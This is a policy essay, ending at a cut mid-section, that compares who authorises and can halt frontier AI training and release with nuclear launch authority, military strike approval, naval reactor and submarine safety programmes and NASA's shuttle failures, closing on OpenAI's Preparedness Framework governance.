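# Decision authority, required confidence and safety delays: frontier AI development compared with military and nuclear operations

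## What is being compared when AI development is set beside war?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*). More than 350 executives and researchers signed it, including the heads of the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

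Armed forces and nuclear programmes have had eighty years to work out how to handle objects that can kill millions of people. Anyone who takes the 2023 statement at its word can put the same questions to an AI company. Who has the authority to go ahead, and who can order a stop? How sure must those people be before they act? What will they give up for safety, in money, in time and in ground lost to rivals? (Whether AI belongs inside weapons or nuclear command systems is a separate question, though the two often come up at the same meetings.)

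### The life of a frontier model

With a frontier model, someone must decide at least five times whether to proceed: before pretraining, before each large round of reinforcement learning, before the model is first used inside the company, before release, and while it remains in service.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, images or audio. This process adjusts the numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside the model. These numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that scientists prepare for governments, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone approves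 this spending before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. Developers reward the model for doing tasks well and penalise it for doing them badly, often on mathematics or coding problems whose answers a program can check. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so approval happens in stages. These decisions matter more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. RL can also do harm during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier RL runs among the company's riskiest work, since they can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

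AI companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it to customers, a practice called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says this period usually lasts weeks or months. It notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies will also use the most advanced future systems internally first. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that rules applying only at release come late, because a company that develops a model in secret and announces it on release may already have put people at risk without the public's knowledge or consent.

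Release makes the model available to customers or the public. A company that publishes the weights for download cannot recall them. If it instead keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can still withdraw the model, so for as long as people use the model, the company has to keep deciding whether to leave it in service.

### Authority, confidence and delay

A chain of command is the sequence of people through whom authority and orders pass. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes armed forces as hierarchical networks in which orders flow from the top to the soldiers who apply force. (AI companies also use the phrase in a different sense, for the ranking of instructions that they train a model to follow.) Decision authority is the recognised power to order or forbid an act. A safety authority is a person or body, such as a nuclear regulator,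 that certifies safety, can stop work and is separate from those responsible for output. A plant manager with a production target is not a safety authority, because the manager is responsible for output.

Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with confidence thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own published rules, its safety framework, require stronger safeguards. A confidence threshold is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting, expressed in numbers or in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in them, along with measures against the theft of weights, limits on misuse and conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI designated its model Astra as having crossed the "Critical" capability threshold for cyberattack, then cleared it for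 release because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The word "sufficiently" expresses a confidence threshold. Safety-critical industries usually support such a judgement with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

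A pause stops training or use that is already under way, while a delay postpones the start of a training run or a release. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. These distinctions can be hard to apply. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models and added that its largest planned RL run was on hold, which sounds like a delay. Two weeks later it wrote that it had "restarted" a large run that was "previously paused". It is unclear from these statements whether OpenAI had stopped a run or postponed one.

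A late release does not imply slower development. The company may keep training the model and using it internally. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that this widens the gap between what insiders have and what the public has seen.

### Three military activities and their AI counterparts

"War" covers several kinds of work, and the comparison with AI development depends on which kind is meant. The most dramatic is the use of force. When a commander orders a strike, the harm is intended and cannot be undone, so checks beforehand establish that the order is genuine and lawful and, in some systems, that a second person agrees. The closest equivalent at an AI company is releasing a model, which is a deliberate step whose consequences fall largely on outsiders, although no company releases a model in order to do damage.

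Most of the time, however, a nuclear force guards weapons that no one intends to fire that day. The dangers are theft, accident and unauthorised use. The AI counterpart to this work is protecting model weights. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls unreleased models "crown jewels" that adversaries want to steal. Protection also depends on the people with access. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points to the Personnel Reliability Program, under which the United States vets the people who work on its nuclear deterrent. He thinks the principle is sound for sensitive uses of AI, but concedes that the programme has had lapses.

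A submarine reactor runs for long periods because the boat needs the power, and any harm would be a by-product of ordinary operation. Engineers monitor the instruments, keep the reactor within preset limits, and shut it down if it exceeds them. Training and internal use of AI models look more like running a reactor than launching a missile, because they go on for weeks, produce something people want, and can go wrong at any time.

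| Military or nuclear activity | Main danger | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Using force | A wrong, unlawful or forged order | Releasing a model |
| Keeping weapons safe and secure | Theft, accident, unauthorised use | Protecting model weights |
| Running dangerous machinery, such as a submarine reactor | Loss of control during normal work | Training a model and using it internally |

The choice of row changes how authority should be arranged. Requiring two people to agree makes sense for a launch but would be a poor rule for an emergency shutdown, where one alert engineer should be enough. Torges adds that nuclear states have reason to protect against forged orders and compromised units, because doing so secures the commander's control. Checks on the commander's own orders meet resistance, since the commander typically has to agree to them. An AI company's chief executive is in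 much the same position.

### Where the comparison comes from

People in Washington usually compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from that project, brought together more than 60 specialists. Several of them objected that the comparison hides the main fact about AI today, which is that the government is neither the sole nor the primary builder. The meeting's first finding was that the analogy is "informative and incomplete".

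*Why Are We at the Mercy of the World’s Weirdest Men?* (2026), a column in DT Next, used the same fact as an accusation, asking readers to imagine the start of the Cold War with the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing and other arms manufacturers controlling the nuclear arsenal. Maness, a colonel, urged policymakers to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026). Three days later, Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

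Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology for at least a decade. Hatz (2025), a researcher at Uppsala University, systematically reviewed their work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that aimed mainly to provide insight into AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, works without recommendations, and arguments for extending existing treaties to AI weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works by the problem they address.

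The first group of works draws on the years around the invention of the atomic bomb. Toby Ord's 2022 study, for example, shows how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and he infers that a leading AI project could not count on a head start long enough to leave its safety work until the last minute. The second group deals with international strategy. Writers in this group tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy, but they borrow ideas about deterrence. In one model from this group, by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner.

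A third body of work covers international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Most of these authors doubt that anyone could copy it for AI, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, and several favour controlling advanced chips instead. The fourth and newest body of work covers domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds it the most hopeful. One proposal would require AI developers, like nuclear operators, to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit.

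Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition and helps them avoid arrangements that failed or would not transfer to AI. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because statesmen once seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The method somewhat favours this conclusion, because an author who dismissed the analogy without working through a nuclear case could not be included in the sample. The review also records the lessons that scholars draw, but does not show that those lessons work. None of the four groups is chiefly about command, meaning who inside the organisation that holds the dangerous technology may order or forbid an act.

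### Yudkowsky's demands on a project's command

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what a trustworthy project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the informal document in November 2017. He lists six requirements: trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, security against spies, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard it is to align an AI (to make it pursue what its builders intend), and enough resources to stay ahead. For each, he describes four levels of performance, which are "token", "improving", "adequate" and "excellent".

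Command, in Yudkowsky's sense, covers both legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, including any AGI already running. The token grade requires only that power does not lie with people who oppose the idea of aligning AGI. A project is improving if a legal contract moves control from the board to the researchers who understand the danger. A project is adequate if the whole command structure, including every board member, fully understands the difficulty and danger. The board must also accept that the technical leaders have measures ready to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI. This reverses a military chain of command, because subordinates hold the means to destroy the asset so that their superiors cannot misuse it. For the excellent grade, no local authority could undo the safety measures, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no idea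 how to move towards that without making things worse.

His alignment requirements add a second check within the project. The technical lead must have proved able to originate new safety measures and must have "effectively unlimited political capital" to see the work done. The project must write down the assumptions its safety depends on and keep checking whether they are true. He gives no probability for any of this and specifies no test the project must pass before proceeding, so the person in charge still decides how much confidence is enough.

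He is more definite about how much time safety would take. He expects at least a year when a project could destroy the world by removing safeguards and running at full power, but could not yet use its AGI safely to prevent others from doing so. A project without a lead over less careful rivals could not safely wait out that year, which is why his "adequate" grade for resources requires a two-year lead. He also adds a grade above "excellent", called "unrealistic", for a single global project, free of bad political masters, that could give up capability for transparency at every step and "take an extra 10+ years to ensure alignment".

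Yudkowsky tells readers not to attempt that last version, because he expects the attempt to produce another dangerous competitor. He also has doubts about military-grade security, because he does not see how a project could get it from a state and still keep its command trustworthy. His criteria are one person's view, predate the current generation of companies and products, and assume a particular scenario for how AGI would arrive. In that scenario, the power to stop is of little use to a project with no time to spare.

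## Who can order or stop the gravest military acts, and has the system worked?

A president answering a missile attack would have minutes, far less than the year that Yudkowsky thinks a safe AGI project would need. American planners designed the nuclear launch system for that short time, so one person decides and everyone else either informs that person or carries out the order. Armed forces handle other grave acts differently. A request to approve an air strike can pass up through several ranks, and on a nuclear-powered submarine, an office outside the fleet sets the limits within which the crew runs the reactor.

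### From warning to launch

Most planning for the use of nuclear weapons happens long before a crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how each president issues or inherits guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. Military planners turn this guidance into targets and strike options, and lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. A military aide then carries the resulting list of options wherever the president goes.

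Satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of rocket engines almost as soon as missiles leave the ground. The data go to the air defence command in Colorado, the command centre at the Pentagon and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Because there have been several false warnings, warning teams give their commanders a first judgement of whether the attack is real. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch.

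Officers meanwhile open an emergency conference over secure lines and add increasingly senior people, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring in the president at once. When discussion turns to nuclear options, the duty officer at the Pentagon centre starts a formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. Some advisers may be unreachable, and the president does not have to consult any of them.

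According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure that the president understood what it meant.

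To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card. The code only shows that the order comes from the right person and does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews take sealed cards from their safes and check that the codes on them match the message.

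On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready to launch about 15 minutes after the order arrives. On land, five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes for launch by turning its keys together at a set time. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if three of the five crews refused. They could launch within two minutes of the order, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

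Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection and transmission, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. That estimate applies only to an attack already on its way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) points out that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

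### Who could refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Launch crews have little basis for refusing. From an underground capsule they cannot tell why the president gave the order or whether the country is under attack, and they presume that an order arriving through the proper channel is legal. Only the head of Strategic Command and the senior officers at the command centre would know enough to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who receives an unexplained order should ask for more information and bring in other advisers, and should refuse if the order is illegal. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

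Questioning a launch order takes time, so it restrains a president who acts without provocation much better than one who believes missiles are coming. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, considers an unprovoked launch very unlikely. But he sees little protection against "the president being erratic in a war", when a commander-in-chief has wide latitude and more strikes can pass as lawful.

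Senior officials have twice tried to improvise a check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Milley gave similar advice near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the power to cancel an order, and lower-ranking officers had no duty to follow their instructions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that earlier reforms were meant to prevent launches that no president had ordered, whereas current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would limit the president's power to order a first strike.

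### Always and never

Engineers want a nuclear weapon to always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. These two demands give *Always/Never* its title, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which designs much of the non-nuclear machinery of American weapons. The demands conflict. For example, a bomb on an aircraft that is ready to take off is quicker to use than a bomb in a vault, but it is also nearer to fuel, engines and people who might make mistakes.

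The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as intended, while safety depends on how things fail. The armed forces treat crew performance as part of reliability. A Strategic Command instruction, examined in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), sets out how to test the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step. A crew that stopped to argue over a genuine order would lower that probability.

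The two-person rule is meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and a 1996 Department of Defense manual adds that each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. Without that knowledge, one could mislead the other. A more recent Department of Defense directive also bars people with Sigma 14 clearance from these teams. That clearance covers secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authority, so the directive separates people who know how to defeat the safeguards from people with access to the weapons.

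Coded locks, called permissive action links, put part of the same protection inside the weapon. The U.S. Air Force describes them as mechanisms that prevent arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code. A 1960 inspection of NATO bases led to their development. Visitors from Congress and the weapons laboratories found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with live American bombs, and the only visible control was a young American sentry. President Kennedy wanted proof that nobody could use such weapons without presidential consent, and in 1962 he ordered locks for those in Europe. On later models, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon.

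Many officers resisted the locks for fear that they would slow a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that in the 1970s the unlocking code at American missile silos was eight zeros, so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Submarines went without an equivalent lock for longer. Knight-Boyle notes that their crews kept some technical ability to launch without outside contact until the Pentagon finished fitting coded devices in 1997.

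These measures all protect the president's control against thieves, allies and subordinates, and none of them limits the president. This supports Torges's observation that commanders accept safeguards that secure their own authority.

### Delegation to commanders, and China's rule

Presidential control began as a restraint on generals. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to drop atomic bombs on Japanese cities, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later described President Truman's part as non-interference. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman stopped further atomic attacks. General George Marshall wrote by hand on a memo from Groves that the next bomb was not to be released over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman had said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide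 when to drop an atomic bomb, and in 1948 the National Security Council made the requirement for presidential authority formal policy.

His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, gave some of that control away because early warning hardly existed in the mid-1950s and the White House had no dependable way to get an order to the forces during an attack. In April 1956 he authorised air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 he had allowed certain commanders to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him or had no time to try. This made a nuclear response to an attack more certain, but made it harder to guarantee that the weapons would never be used wrongly. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action and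 could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

Standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. At a meeting in October 1968, every adviser present urged Lyndon Johnson to change the orders, and he did. His changes included telling commanders to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. Later presidents gradually withdrew the remaining powers. The last known formal one, which let the head of North American air defence use small nuclear weapons under strict conditions, ended in 1992.

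No commander ever used delegated authority, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, because the conditions for using it never arose. Kehler attributes the retreat from delegation to a growing recognition that its risks outweighed its benefits. Better communications also made the retreat practical, because once an order could reach the forces in minutes, presidents no longer had to choose between losing the ability to retaliate and trusting a general in the field.

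China dealt with the same fear of a surprise attack differently. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's supreme military body, and no public document gives a lower commander the power to launch. For decades China also kept most warheads in central storage, away from the missiles, so a rogue missile unit would have had no warheads to fire. Chinese planners accepted that this might delay retaliation by hours or days. China may now be moving towards a faster response. The Pentagon has reported that it is filling new missile silos and building the warning systems it would need to launch before incoming warheads land. China has not made public how the commission's members would reach a decision or whether its chairman could act alone.

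### Strikes that need higher approval

American forces have required higher-ranking approval for conventional air strikes that are expected to kill more civilians. Before a planned strike, analysts map the area the chosen weapon would damage and look for buildings inside it. They try to reduce the damage by using a smaller bomb, another angle or a delayed fuse. If buildings remain at risk, they use tables of normal occupancy to estimate how many people would be inside at that hour. A commander may approve the strike if the estimate is below a set limit, but must otherwise send the request up the chain of command.

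During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that limit was 30 civilians, and any strike above it needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Michael Gordon of the *New York Times* reported that year that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. This shows that higher-ranking officials are not necessarily more reluctant to approve a strike. The rule may still have been useful, since commanders may have dropped or redesigned strikes they did not want to defend to Rumsfeld.

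A superior can also change the limit. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, many more than before. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said they were lawful.

The decision also depends on an estimate made by subordinates. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because officers had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber. Estimating how many bystanders a strike would kill does not prevent this kind of error, because the estimate does not count the target as a civilian.

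### Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

A reactor or a submarine hull needs someone who can object on technical grounds, whatever their rank. The US Navy learned part of this from the loss of USS *Thresher*, which sank with 129 men during a deep dive on 10 April 1963. A court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably failed and that seawater had disabled electrical equipment. The reactor then shut down, and the boat lost the propulsion it needed to reach the surface. If this account is right, shutting down the reactor, which is normally the safe choice, helped sink the boat.

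Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface. The Navy limited each boat's depth and manoeuvres until the boat had passed an independent recertification. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a programme manager cannot relax a requirement without approval from both the organisation that owns the technical requirements and the separate organisation that verifies compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since SUBSAFE began. That boat, USS *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 and had not been certified.

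Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal, including crew training. The fleet operates the reactors day to day, within limits that an independent division of the office sets. The office's director serves for at least eight years. By 2003 the nuclear fleet had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The office is not purely a safety authority, because it also designs and maintains the reactors it regulates, but it is not responsible for a ship's mission or a shipyard's deadline.

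NASA was studying both programmes when it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. Its *NNBE Interim Report*, on SUBSAFE, came out on 20 December 2002. Less than a month later, a piece of foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam and used the Navy as its benchmark.

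| | Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE | NASA's shuttle programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technical requirements | A technical authority outside programme management | The programme itself |
| Exemptions | Few, with outside approval | Easier to obtain |
| Money for safety work | Separate from the programme and fairly immune to budget pressure | Largely from the activities under review |
| Dissent | Leaders ask for it; if none appears, management must do the critical examination | Objections had difficulty rising through the hierarchy |
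| Past accidents | Regular training on *Thresher*, *Scorpion* and even *Challenger* | Informal and voluntary use of lessons |

NASA had already received this advice after the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created an office at headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still got most of their funding from the work they reviewed. During *Columbia*'s flight, a team of engineers wanted photographs of the damaged wing. Managers had decided that foam was a maintenance issue before anyone had finished an analysis, and they saw no need for the photographs.

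NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) connects such decisions with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance. People who see an anomaly many times without disaster come to treat it as normal. NASA's "allegiance to hierarchy" was part of the culture in which this happened.

### Goldsboro, Thule and Minot

Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon by accident, but several people have come close, so the weapons' record is harder to interpret than the reactors'.

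On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. As one bomb left the aircraft, the forces on it pulled out safety pins and started the arming sequence. Its parachute opened, its timers ran, and it produced a firing signal when it landed. A switch that the crew had left at "safe" blocked the signal. Investigators found the same switch on the other bomb at "armed", apparently because the impact had moved it, but that bomb had not completed earlier steps in the sequence.

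Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit in the aircraft as it broke up could have bypassed the switch. One could still count the outcome as a success for redundancy, since at least one safeguard worked in each bomb.

Jones's colleagues later showed that fire and crushing could create unexpected electrical paths in older bombs. The Department of Defense describes their remedy, which is now standard. "Stronglinks" are barriers that open only to a particular pattern of signals, and "weaklinks" are parts that a weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail early in a fire or crash. A modern weapon typically has two stronglinks with different patterns, so that one flaw cannot open both. Sandia's managers urged the government in 1974 to refit or retire the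 older weapons. They had no authority to take a weapon out of service, and some weapons without the new design stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

The accident at Thule, Greenland, came from an attempt to improve safety. Strategic Air Command worried that the Soviet Union might destroy the missile-warning radar there before it could report an attack, so it kept a bomber circling nearby as a second source of information. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the bomber's cabin, and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosive in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, later worked out that if one bomb had produced a nuclear blast near the radar, commanders in America would have lost contact with the base and the bomber while their sensors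 reported a nuclear detonation, which is what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack.

In the third case, on 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing that the missiles carried dummies. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight, flew to Louisiana the next day and was there for hours before someone noticed. Nothing exploded, but for about 36 hours no one knew that the warheads were missing. Handlers at the storage site, the crew that moved the missiles and the bomber's own crew all had a duty to check. The navigator did look, but only at the missiles under one wing, which carried dummies.

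The 2007 Minot incident fits well with Sagan's argument, in a 2004 paper on redundancy in nuclear security, that extra checkers can make each checker less careful because everyone assumes that someone else has done the job.

### Are such accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. Operators there cut back the cooling water because their instruments made it look as if the reactor had too much. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will occasionally combine into a disaster whatever the operators do. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see at the time, and tightly coupled if one failure spreads to the next part before anyone can step in. Perrow placed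 nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this class.

Perrow's theory implies that a complex system needs people on the spot with the authority to investigate and improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs people to obey prepared instructions quickly. He thought that no organisation could do both at the same moment. He also distrusted added safety devices, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

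In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley looked for organisations that did what Perrow thought impossible. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of two aircraft carriers. On a carrier at sea, aircraft may land about once a minute on a deck crowded with fuel, weapons and very young sailors. The researchers found a strict hierarchy, but when work became fast or dangerous, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a hazard, without asking a superior first.

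Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, added that such a right depends on how people behave towards each other. He and his colleagues describe a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day they honoured the seaman at a ceremony. Weick also studied the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A Dutch flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. His captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, said it was and continued the take-off.

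Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded in favour of Perrow. He chose American nuclear command because it should have favoured the optimists, since it had plenty of money, isolated and disciplined staff, and leaders who dreaded an accident. He still found a long list of dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in such a hurry to ready the first Minuteman missiles that they worked around the safeguards against an unauthorised launch. He also found that commanders often protected their units' reputations instead of learning from mistakes.

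Both sides have a weak point. The Berkeley group studied organisations with good records, so its work cannot show whether organisations that fail have the same habits. La Porte replied to critics that his group had never claimed to offer a recipe for perfect safety. Perrow's theory sets no date by which an accident must happen, so a decade without one does not count against it.

A long period without an accident is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion had been constant, 80 years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one every 27 years. The same calculation for naval reactors gives an upper limit of about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, or one every 18 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

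Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT objected in 2009 that the dispute confuses reliability with safety. A part can work exactly as designed and still contribute to a disaster, as when a submarine's reactor shuts down while the submarine is sinking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories. It wanted NASA to have the culture that high-reliability researchers describe, because managers who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could remove. It also accepted Perrow's warning that adding layers of protection is not always the best choice.

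### Rank, redundancy and the right to stop

There is evidence that reserving the gravest decisions for senior leaders helps prevent acts that no leader ordered. Presidents took back powers they had given to commanders, added codes and locks, and closed off several ways a subordinate could have started a war. There is little evidence that it catches mistakes, because leaders may make the mistake themselves or receive it from subordinates as a confident estimate. At Tenerife and at NASA, senior people dismissed relevant doubts held by people junior to them.

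How much redundancy helps depends on whether the safeguards can fail for the same reason. Two stronglinks that require different signal patterns are hard to defeat together, but several groups of airmen who each trust the group before them provide little more than one check. Even a separate safeguard can create a new danger, as the bomber at Thule did.

An independent right to stop has the best record of the three, though the evidence comes from comparing organisations that differ in many other ways. Besides the Navy, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with no stake in schedule or cost, which must verify in writing that a US Air Force rocket is ready before it launches. Under this arrangement, 2.9 per cent of launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. The military's larger budgets or its choice of rockets may explain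 some of that gap.

The right to stop work achieves little on its own. NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the Board found that this was not true in practice. The Navy's technical authorities, by contrast, own the requirements, employ their own experts and do not depend on the programme for money, so a manager in a hurry has to persuade them. In 2002 a task force had recommended a similar arrangement for the shuttle, in which an independent safety body would hold one of three keys to every launch. The Board did not consider the third key a perfect solution, but it wanted an independent body with the power to halt preparations. The Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, explained at a hearing covered by SpaceNews that once pressure over cost and schedule returned, he did not want safety to depend on top managers stepping in at the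 last moment.

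## Who decides at an AI company, and who can overrule them?

Safety at the leading AI companies depends largely on top managers, an arrangement Admiral Gehman wanted to avoid for the shuttle. Staff test a model and write up the results, a committee of colleagues advises, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. The companies differ mainly in who else would know about a bad decision and whether anyone could reverse it.

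### OpenAI's committee, chief executive and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a decision. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and it can ask for deeper study if the tests are inconclusive.

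If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

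Every recommendation from the group goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. A member who objected too often could lose the seat at the next renewal, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years.

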